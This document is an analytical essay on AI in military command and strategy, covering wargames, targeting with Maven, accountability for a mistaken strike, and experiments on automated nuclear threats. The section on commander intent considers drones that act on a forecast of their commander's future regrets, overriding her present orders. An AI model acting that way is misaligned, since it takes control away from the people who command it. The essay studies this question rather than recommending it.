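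Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 went less well. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame set in the Pacific in which one team could consult Donovan, a Scale AI product that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. When they allowed it, the players immediately asked Donovan for a plan and got one that looked sensible. Half an hour into the game, they realised they didn't have the resources to carry it out. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

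In the other exercise, a class of army strategists proposed an American response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first suggestion, but neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a failure of abduction, because Donovan did not suggest a possibility missing from the material it was given. But the students missed it too, and an experienced instructor noticed the omission. The exercise shows that Donovan was a poor substitute for the instructor, but not that it was worse than the students.

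Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They give no scores for teams with and without AI, and much better models than GPT-4o have appeared since. Still, the wargame illustrates how people who start from a machine's plan may stop looking for a different one. The Nellis figures would not show this, because a trial that rates each plan separately can't measure it.

In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a college of China's National Defence University had built a "virtual commander" to replace senior officers in computer wargames, rather than to help their staff. The researchers could adjust its personality, and they limited its memory so that it would forget things as people do. They confined it to the laboratory. An army might find such a machine useful to practise against, even if it would never let one give real orders.

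### Faster work and smaller staffs

The evidence that AI speeds up parts of staff work is fairly good, although most of it comes from officials and companies with something to promote. Whitworth said that during an exercise, one targeting cell had cut the time between detecting and attacking a target from hours to minutes. It is less clear that whole headquarters make decisions faster. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) cites a Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders took longer to decide because they stopped to question the AI's reasoning. The delay may have been worthwhile. A commander who gets intelligence in ten minutes rather than five hours can use the time saved to think, unless she fears that her opponent will act sooner.

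The evidence for smaller staffs rests mostly on one comparison. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find and fire at targets. Probasco reported that about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that had handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her study drew on interviews with members of the corps and others, whom she did not name. Whitworth repeated the comparison in 2025, but Pfaff, citing Probasco's study, says only that the work had once required "significantly more people".

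He is right to be careful, because the 20 worked in an exercise, where nobody was bombing their headquarters, and they benefited from two decades of improvements in ordinary computers and networks as well as AI. If Maven accounts for even part of the difference, though, the change is large. A headquarters of 20 could move often and would give off fewer radio signals, which matters a great deal when enemy drones are looking for it.

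War on the Rocks proposes shrinking the headquarters staff who produce information and mostly keeping those who coordinate it and answer for it. That seems sensible, but young officers learn to recognise a bad intelligence report partly by writing many reports. If software writes them, the army will need another way to train people to notice the software's mistakes. Each casualty or software failure also does more harm to a smaller staff.

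### Mission command with one model

Mission command requires a commander to leave the method to her subordinates. AI could make this easier, because it can give a captain information that only a general's staff used to have. It could also weaken mission command without anyone changing the rules. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Theo Lipsky, an army captain who teaches at West Point, argues that if officers at every level consult the same model, the army has centralised its thinking in that model.

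Suppose a brigade commander tells three captains to take a town and leaves the route to them. One who distrusts bridges might choose the ford, another might wait for dark, and the third might go straight down the main road. If all three follow the same model's advice, they are likely to approach in the same way, even though no superior ordered it. An enemy who knows how the model plans can then prepare for all of them. The captains also no longer contribute the local ingenuity that mission command is meant to use.

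Armies already make officers think alike by sending them to the same schools and giving them the same manuals, because units that behave predictably can work together. A single model could also give three captains different advice if each described the ground in front of him differently. Lipsky's more worrying point is that a captain might trust the model over what he can see. Nobody seems to have measured how much more alike officers become when they share a model, though an exercise could easily test this.

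Until 2026 the Pentagon depended on one model, Anthropic's Claude, for the language-model functions in Maven. Then Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to CSIS, the under-secretary Emil Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised that it would not be again. Using several models would reduce the risk that an error by one company, or a dispute with it, affects every headquarters at once. But it would do little for Lipsky's captains if they all used the model the army recommended that year.

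Lipsky suggests training officers to plan without AI before they plan with it, and testing throughout their careers whether they can still plan without it. He would also give them faulty models in exercises and grade them on whether they notice. These exercises are a particularly good idea because they would show the army how well its officers can catch errors under pressure, which assurances about human judgment cannot.

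### Plans that the commander can't explain

Hill and Blair are concerned with commanders who become the agents of a machine. Their example is Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant planned to leave his supply lines behind and march deep into Confederate territory. William Tecumseh Sherman, an excellent general, thought the plan reckless, but he carried out his part and the plan worked. Hill and Blair expect AI to propose plans that look as foolish to a modern commander as Grant's did to Sherman. They argue that the more original a plan is, the harder it will be to understand, and that the machine's explanation may be a comforting story with little connection to how it reached the plan.

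The evidence cited for machine decisions too brilliant for people to understand comes from games such as Go and StarCraft, where a program can practise millions of times and always learns whether it won. No military system in use in 2026 is known for such decisions. These systems mostly produce plans that a competent staff would produce more slowly. But a commander with a few minutes to review an ordinary plan that balances thousands of details may still be unable to explain why it is good, even if any one of the details would make sense to her.

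Sherman had good reasons to obey a plan he disliked. He knew Grant, had fought beside him, and could argue with him. Hill and Blair want to replace this kind of trust with cross-checking, as artillery units do when two people separately calculate a gun's aim. Several independently built AI systems would work on the same problem. The commander could have more confidence in the plan if they agreed, and people would examine the reasons for any disagreement.

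This check would catch many blunders, including some that come from relying on one model. But independent systems may share errors if they learned from much the same text. The check is also badly suited to the case Hill and Blair begin with. If Grant had asked several good generals to plan the Vicksburg campaign separately, most of them would presumably have agreed with Sherman. The check would have flagged Grant's plan as an anomaly and handed it to someone who, by assumption, couldn't understand it. Independent checking works for artillery calculations because they have a correct answer that two people can reach separately, but a surprising strategy is valuable because few people would have reached it.

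### Which intention the machine should follow

In Payne's problem of intent, by contrast, the machine is the agent. It could follow its commander's original, present or future wishes, which can differ greatly.

At six in the morning, a brigade commander orders armed drones to destroy any military vehicle that crosses a certain bridge before dark. At eight, the enemy jams her link to the drones. At nine, she agrees to a truce so that the enemy can move its wounded across the bridge, and ten trucks set off. Eight carry wounded soldiers, but the other two, in breach of the truce, carry anti-aircraft missiles that will shoot down one of her helicopters the next day.

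- If the drones do what she wanted at six, they destroy all ten trucks and kill the wounded.
- If they do what she wants now, they let all ten cross. But they can't receive her new order, so they would have to guess that there is a truce.
- If they do what she will wish they had done, once she has lost the helicopter, they destroy two trucks and spare eight.

The last of these would be dangerous as a general rule, though it may look the wisest. The drones would have to detect the missiles and also predict how she would feel about them tomorrow. Her later wishes depend partly on what the drones do, so there is no settled future opinion for them to predict. If the enemy answered the attack on the two trucks by killing prisoners, she might wish that the drones had never fired. A commander whose machines act on their forecast of her regrets also loses the power to give them an order she might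 regret, and she may have a right to give such an order.

Following the commander's present wishes seems best whenever the machine can find out what they are. For when it can't, she could have the drones stop firing as soon as they lose contact, but then the enemy can protect its trucks by jamming the radio. She could instead let them continue for an hour. That would work in this case, because the hour would end just as she agreed to the truce, but on another day it might end just as an enemy column reached the bridge. She has to choose the rule at six in the morning, when she can only guess what will happen later.

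A human lieutenant at the bridge would face the same difficulty but have more ways to resolve it. He might see men on stretchers, hold his fire, and send someone to ask. A language model on board a drone could perhaps also decide to hold fire after seeing the stretchers, which would make it a better agent than the rigid optimiser Payne first imagined. But the lieutenant's commander knows roughly how cautious he is because she has worked with him, whereas the drone's next software update may change how readily it fires.

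Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects the commander's statement of intent to become decisive if highly capable AI makes war too fast for human thought. The commander would then rely more on that statement and have less chance to correct it.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied outdated intelligence that still showed it as part of the base, although it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016.

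It is unclear whether AI contributed. Klare reports a preliminary American assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also reports that officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed human error. Both accounts could be true. If the records listed the building as a barracks, even an accurate program would have put it on the target list, and a person who checked the list only against the same records would have approved it.

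Several people could have prevented the strike. An analyst could have updated the record, whoever connected the database to the targeting process could have marked old entries, and the officer who approved the target could have asked for a recent photograph. The commander who set the pace of the first day could have given that officer more time. Each contributed a little to the mistake and could blame someone else. AI adds the software's developers to the list and gives the officer another excuse, that her superiors had told her to use the system.

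Armies traditionally hold a commander responsible for everything her unit does, but a failure usually damages her career rather than sending her to prison. She commits a crime if she orders an unlawful attack, or if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing. An honest mistake usually meets neither condition. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, because its crew had mistaken the hospital for a building that the Taliban had seized. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime. Responsibility was divided among many people even though no AI system chose the target.

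AI makes it harder to assign responsibility for a mistaken strike if commanders treat a person's approval as proof that someone considered the target. The officer can then say that she relied on the system, while her commander says that an officer reviewed every strike. It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they controlled. An officer who ignores a visible warning should answer for that. If a commander gives 20 people 1,000 recommendations an hour to review, each person has 72 seconds per recommendation, and the commander should answer for the errors that nobody could find in that time. A minister who approves a system without adequate tests should answer for the errors that those tests would have found.

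That requires records of who chose the pace, how old each piece of intelligence was, and what the software recommended, as well as people whose job is to examine them. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, which found that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had halved the staff of the Pentagon's main testing office and closed its centre for protecting civilians. With fewer investigators, it will be harder to determine whether the next such strike resulted from a bad record, a bad recommendation or an officer not having time to read either.

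## What changes and what continues in strategy between states

Governments use armed forces to change what other governments do, and finding targets faster may or may not help with that. In 2018 Payne predicted that small advantages in AI would become decisive, that force would become less risky for the states that used it, and that attackers would gain over defenders. He also expected AI to spread through every level of violence, with no clear threshold like the one around nuclear weapons. The wars in Ukraine and Iran provide some evidence on all four predictions, but neither is a clean test. Pilots still steered most of the drones in Ukraine in 2025, and the United States attacked Iran with better aircraft and missiles as well as better software.

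### Small advantages

Payne thought the distinction that mattered would be "between the best algorithm and the rest". A slightly better system wins any one fight only slightly more often, but the advantage adds up over many fights. Suppose two swarms of drones fight one-against-one duels until one side has no drones left, and the better software wins 55 per cent of the duels. With 20 drones on each side, the better swarm wins the battle nearly three times in four. With 500 on each side, it wins more than 99 times in 100, though it usually loses about 400 drones.

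A crude nuclear arsenal can deter a much better one, because only a few bombs need to get through, whereas the second-best drone swarm may achieve very little. Governments would also struggle to know beforehand whose AI was better, since satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the quality of an algorithm. Payne feared that this uncertainty would encourage brinkmanship and miscalculation.

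In the example, the 55 per cent stays the same in every duel, but advantages in Ukraine have been less stable. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, and Ukraine was soon making its own. Each side has copied or countered the other's improvements before they could decide the war. Payne allowed for temporary leads of this kind, and he may still be right about a war between two armies with mature AI, which hasn't happened.

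### Force with fewer casualties

The states most likely to have good military AI are rich ones that dislike losing soldiers. If machines take the risks, these states might start wars that they would once have avoided. They might also be more willing to step in against a small aggressor that had counted on their reluctance, which could deter it. Payne didn't claim to know which effect would be larger. He also worried that allies without advanced AI might contribute little to a campaign except legitimacy, and might become client states. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, made any war between their owners more dangerous for both.

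The war in Ukraine suggests that machines reduce the risk to soldiers only when just one side has them. Both armies have drones, and the war has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

The war with Iran was much more one-sided. Head Topics' *U.S. and Iran Tensions Surge as Strait of Hormuz Fighting Intensifies* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a report that is hard to trace, says that the United States had lost 69 drones by late November. If that is roughly right, the United States lost no pilots with them. But the war hurt other people. Reuters' *Iran says US peace contacts continue* (2026) describes repeated Iranian drone and missile fire on the Gulf states, attacks on tankers, and damage to the world economy.

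War is partly a test of how much each side will suffer for what it wants, and robots let a state kill without risking its soldiers' lives. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023) argued that an enemy facing robots can't tell whether the other side uses them because they work best or because it fears casualties. The enemy may try to find out by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots, or making it last longer.

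Iran did widen and prolong the war. But it had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz for decades, and the Americans also flew crewed aircraft, so this might have happened without AI. Lindsay does identify a weakness in the idea of low-risk force. A state that wins without risk may not persuade its enemy that it would keep fighting if the risk returned.

### Whether attackers gain

Payne gave two reasons to expect AI to favour the attacker. The attacker chooses when to begin, and with fast enough machines that advantage might be enough. Machines would also lack people's attachment to what they already hold. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, strongly favour the defender, provided the defender's weapons survive the first strike.

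On the ground in Ukraine, better sensors have mostly helped the defender, because an attacker has to move and moving troops are easier to detect and hit. Drones monitor the front constantly, and troops who gather for an assault usually come under attack before they reach the enemy. Russia gained only about 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025.

Stationary targets are more vulnerable. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries it had smuggled close to Russian air bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, while American officials estimated about 20 hits. Ukraine said people flew the drones, with AI to take over if the signal failed. The smuggling probably mattered more than the software, but the raid shows that cheap drones can damage part of a nuclear arsenal left in the open.

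Destroying a whole arsenal is far harder. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, explains why in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), using the example of missiles on mobile launchers. An attacker has to track every launcher at once, send the locations to his own forces, and hit each launcher before it drives away. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 13 kilometres in 20 minutes. If there are 50 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, he has only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

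Horowitz also doubts Payne's suggestion that shoals of robots could hunt submarines. Small underwater vehicles have little power, radio barely works under water, and monitoring even a narrow passage would take a very large number of sensors. Better batteries and electronics could change this, so he calls the matter unclear. For now, Payne's prediction seems right for surprise attacks on exposed targets but doubtful for attacks on a prepared army or a well-hidden arsenal.

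### A technology without a threshold

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, which helps to sustain the taboo against using nuclear weapons. AI use has no such clear threshold, because the same methods can schedule a lorry, guide a drone and rank targets for a missile. Payne thought a state with good AI might therefore dominate a conventional opponent at any intensity of fighting. If both states had good AI, he saw a danger that each would automate its escalation to keep up with the other.

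Of the four predictions, this one has the most support. In Ukraine, some drones now guide themselves over the last part of the flight, where jamming is worst, and nobody could name the day they crossed a threshold. American military headquarters adopted Maven for paperwork as well as air strikes. People have criticised the use of AI in Iran, but the reaction was far milder than a nuclear explosion would have caused.

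States still refrain from using nuclear weapons. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites press reports that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon as high as 50 per cent if its lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Russia made nuclear threats but didn't carry them out, even after Ukraine attacked Russian bombers.

Without a threshold, it is hard to say what an agreement on military AI should forbid. About sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration that encourages responsible use of military AI. Horowitz suggests adding an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the one the American and Soviet navies used to prevent misunderstandings at sea. He admits that a state can't tell from the outside how autonomous a rival's drone is. A state would also struggle to convince others that a software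 accident really was an accident.

### Less time and stranger signals

Deterrence requires each side to understand what the other is threatening and to have time to respond. Machine decisions could interfere with both.

Even if AI is kept out of nuclear weapons systems, it could reduce the time leaders have to make nuclear decisions. If AI makes conventional war much faster, a government may fear that it will lose before it can consider its nuclear options. It might then plan to launch as soon as it has warning of an attack, or authorise officers in advance to fire. Horowitz adds that leaders in a hurry rely more on snap judgment than on careful reasoning. But AI could also give leaders a few more minutes to ask whether a warning is real, by recognising a launch sooner.

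That depends on whether the software can be trusted, and nobody has the data to find out. Engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks because there has never been a large nuclear attack. An enemy could also try to hack the system or feed it false signals. AI Frontiers points out that it has long been difficult to protect AI systems against deliberate deception.

A machine may also misread a signal that a person would understand. During a crisis, a government might move bombers forward to show determination, then leave them parked in the open to show that it isn't about to attack. A human analyst might consider the two gestures together, but a system trained to look for preparations for war might report only that the bombers had moved. The language models in Payne's nuclear games likewise often misread each other's accidents.

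### A threat that nobody can call off

Machine decisions might strengthen deterrence in one respect, because a machine might carry out a threat that no sane leader would.

Suppose Russia threatens to attack Britain with a nuclear weapon unless NATO stays out of a war. The British may reasonably conclude that the Russian president is bluffing, because Britain can retaliate and carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly gives up the ability to back down. War on the Rocks adds that the nuclear taboo also makes a leader's threats less believable, and that a computer can launch regardless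 of the taboo or the risk of retaliation.

Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz tested this idea on members of the British public and Members of Parliament in *Out of the Loop Again*, first released in May 2025. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

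In one version, Putin would decide whether to fire. In the other, he has announced that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the second, the system is switched on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether they would support intervening. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

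| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for intervening | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

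In the 2023 study, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed intervening against the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported intervening, depending on the version. The effects in the 2024 public study were less clear, possibly because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

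Oddly, the MPs thought the automated threat no more likely to be carried out, but were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had given in to such an unusual threat. The study's design could also have influenced their answers, since each MP read both versions and many were probably able to guess which difference the researchers were interested in.

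The experiment also removes the main difficulty with such a threat, which is proving that it is real. Outsiders cannot see whether a government has switched on a launch system, or kept a way to switch it off, the way a driver can see a steering wheel fly out of the window. A real government would have every reason to claim that it had no override while keeping one. Schwartz and Horowitz had intelligence agencies confirm the threat in their scenario, and say that later research should study the uncertainty.

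The result both supports and weakens Payne's argument. It is the clearest example of how taking a human mind out of strategy could change what an opponent does. But the computer in the scenario follows a preset rule, as the sensors of the Soviet Perimeter system did, and the threat is credible because the computer doesn't think. A system able to weigh the consequences might decide not to fire, and the British could hope that it would. A more intelligent machine might therefore make the threat less believable.

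The same feature makes the threat extremely dangerous, because no one can persuade the computer to call off a launch, whether it is justified or mistaken. Schwartz and Horowitz state clearly that no state should build such a system, even though their results suggest why one might want to.

### Confidence in the second strike

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take that risk depends mainly on its confidence in its second strike. A government that trusts its submarines to survive has little to gain from a faster but less reliable way of firing, but one that expects to lose its leaders and communications in the first few minutes might decide that an unreliable machine is better than no retaliation. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted.

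He adds that the danger changes as people get used to a technology. At first they tend to trust it too much. After some failures they may trust it too little, as Union generals did with breech-loading rifles in the American Civil War, and their expectations match what it can do only later. The danger is greatest in the early period, if enthusiasm leads a state to put a system into service before it is reliable.

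The two superpowers of the Cold War fit Horowitz's argument fairly well. Soviet engineers doubted that their leaders could survive an attack, and they designed an automatic trigger. The United States, with more confidence in its forces, chose not to make its new B-21 bomber an uncrewed nuclear aircraft. Russia is also interested in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that might wait for years near an enemy coast. This interest fits the argument less well, since Russia already has submarines and mobile missiles that would be very hard to destroy. Horowitz attributes the interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear ones.

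He recognises that AI could complicate his argument by lowering a state's confidence. If a rival seems to be getting better at tracking its mobile missiles, a government that once felt secure may start to consider automation, whether or not the rival could really find them all. A government's beliefs about AI might then do as much harm as AI itself.

The type of government may matter too. AI Frontiers argued that a dictator would be the least likely leader to share power with a machine. Horowitz thinks that a dictator might prefer a machine to officers who could disobey or overthrow him. Both views are plausible, and the answer may depend on whether the dictator fears his officers more than the programmers who build the machine.

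Very little is known about AI in today's nuclear command systems. Horowitz calls the evidence nascent at best. Cold War automation followed written rules. In the United States, for example, a person had to activate the system that sent out a launch order, and the rest was automatic. As far as is publicly known, no state lets a machine-learning system order a launch. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control, but Russia has not. Outsiders don't know whether AI already helps produce the warnings that leaders receive.

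Horowitz would like nuclear states to agree to keep people in charge of every launch. But the states he worries about most, those with the least confidence in their second strike, would have the least reason to sign.

### What automation needs from institutions

Lindsay doubts that machines will take over much of war. He and Avi Goldfarb argued earlier that easier prediction makes data and judgment more valuable. Lindsay builds on this by arguing that good data and clear judgment come from institutions, meaning the rules, standards and shared expectations that let people cooperate.

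A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because it has standard maps, records of millions of trips, and passengers who want much the same thing. Courts enforce its contracts, and its cars are not under attack. In war, records are few, every campaign is different, allies and ministries disagree about what they want, and an enemy tries to make the data wrong. Lindsay concludes that automation works in war only where institutions supply stable problems and shared data. These conditions are more common in logistics, personnel and routine intelligence work than in combat.

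He goes through eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, from a list by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include large sets of examples, clear feedback, and a task that doesn't change quickly. The last condition is a problem for people who expect AI to make war faster, because the situation would then change more quickly and the AI would become less reliable.

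Lindsay's best historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist who advised on its software, resigned because he thought nobody could make it reliable. The system would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against missiles and decoys that the enemy could alter on the day. No test could reproduce those conditions. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam, but there would be no time for repairs in a nuclear war. Machine learning copes with variety much better than the programs Parnas knew, but it doesn't make a realistic test possible.

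Lindsay expects automated armies to need more people to maintain the data, repair the systems and argue about what they are for. He also expects enemies to attack the data.

Lindsay joked in 2023 that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away. Three years later, American headquarters were using AI to find thousands of targets. This doesn't refute him, because Maven depends on shared data of the kind he describes. The strike on the school in Minab, where the shared record was years out of date, also fits his argument. But the argument is rather too easy to defend, because Lindsay can credit good institutions when a system works and blame bad ones when it fails. To test it properly, someone would have to say in advance which military tasks are stable enough to automate, and then see which systems succeeded.

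### The war with Iran

The war with Iran is the best available test of what faster targeting can achieve between states. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran before, in June 2025, when American bombers hit three nuclear sites. The raid succeeded, but three official sources disagreed about what it had achieved. President Trump said it had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. The Associated Press' *Trump says US and Iranian officials will talk next week* (2025) reported that an American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at only a few months, while Israel's atomic energy commission put it at many years. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months later.

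In the 2026 campaign, American forces hit thousands of targets with Maven's help, and American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. But no public assessment seems to separate the software's contribution from that of the aircraft, missiles and Israeli intelligence. The number of targets hit is also a poor guide to how much of Iran's strength was left. Iran still had enough to keep attacking ships and its neighbours.

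Politically, the campaign settled very little:

- **Spring:** talks in Islamabad ended without an agreement.
- **June:** the two sides signed a memorandum. Early in July, according to The American Conservative's *Iran Negotiations Day 15*, Iran's chief negotiator said that inspectors would not be allowed into the bombed nuclear sites under any circumstances.
- **July:** the United States reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports after Iran attacked merchant ships, as the Associated Press' *Tehran threatens to halt all Mideast energy exports* (2026) reported.
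- **August:** the memorandum lapsed, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026).
- **September:** Iran announced seven conditions for a settlement, and Trump rejected its plan.
- **December:** Iran's security chief still insisted on all seven, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, and the blockade continued.

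Killing the supreme leader didn't change Iran's position either. Mediafax's *Iranul ordonă înăsprirea blocadei din Strâmtoarea Ormuz* (2026) reports that in November the head of the army invoked orders from the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, when calling for tighter control of the strait. In the same month Iran ruled out sending its highly enriched uranium abroad. A spokesman for parliament's national security committee described leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a serious national demand. He doesn't speak for the government, but a state that has lost a war to better conventional weapons has an obvious reason to want nuclear weapons, which even a crude programme can provide.

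Whether this was a failure depends on what the war was for. Trump has said that he no longer needs a deal because the blockade keeps Iran in check. He may have succeeded if he only wanted to weaken Iran, but by December he had not secured an agreement for Iran to give up its nuclear programme.

The remaining instruments are strikingly old. The United States was relying on a blockade, and had turned back or redirected at least 163 ships. Iran claimed that tankers were hitting its mines, but seldom offered evidence. The closure of the strait was incomplete, since 114 ships crossed with American help in three days of November. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, as states at war usually do.

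People also decided when to fight, for familiar reasons. Trump promised not to attack before the November elections. After his party did badly, he called new strikes "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). Two weeks later he said that strikes could resume after the New Year. The Associated Press reported that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had nearly ordered an attack but held back because he lacked American support. His office called the report false.

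The war shows that a state can find and hit targets at an extraordinary rate and still be unable to make its enemy agree to anything. Bombing often failed to settle political disputes before AI, too. Faster targeting may still have been useful, since a slower campaign might have achieved less or led to more American deaths.

### How both claims can be true

Payne's claim conflicts less with the case for continuity than it seems to, because it is about who or what decides, while the case for continuity is mostly about the situation that any decision-maker faces.

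If Washington and Tehran had each handed the war to a machine, along with its government's aims, the American machine still could not have determined how long Iran could bear the blockade. The Iranian machine would have had better information about this, and good reason to exaggerate Iran's endurance. Neither could have been sure that the other would keep an agreement. This uncertainty comes from facing an opponent with secrets and different aims, so it would remain even if machines made the decisions on both sides. The machines might still have behaved very differently from Trump and Khamenei. With no concern for prestige, they might have agreed in an afternoon to reopen the strait in return for an end to the blockade, or held out for years after people would have given up.

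In the actual war, software helped choose which buildings to hit, while people chose whether to fight, what to demand and when to stop. Software's role in targeting is a real change in who decides, but at a level well below what would make Payne's argument about strategy true.

Some future events would count against the case for continuity. One would be a war in which a state with slightly better AI quickly defeated a well-armed rival, and the loser then kept to the settlement. One such war might be luck, but several would suggest that small advantages had become decisive and that friction no longer protected the weaker side. Another would be a government pursuing a war aim that an inquiry could trace to an AI system's recommendation rather than to any person's own view. Lindsay's argument would be seriously weakened if automation worked well in fast, confused fighting where the data were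 poor and the enemy kept changing tactics.

Payne's claim would look weaker if systems became far more capable and leaders still made the important choices themselves. The better evidence for this would be records of several crises in which leaders raised options that the software had not, leaders rejected its advice when they had reason to, and no automated defence started or escalated a clash. Promises of human control wouldn't be enough. The claim would also matter less if machines took over the important choices but made the same ones people would have.

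More targets per hour would count against neither.
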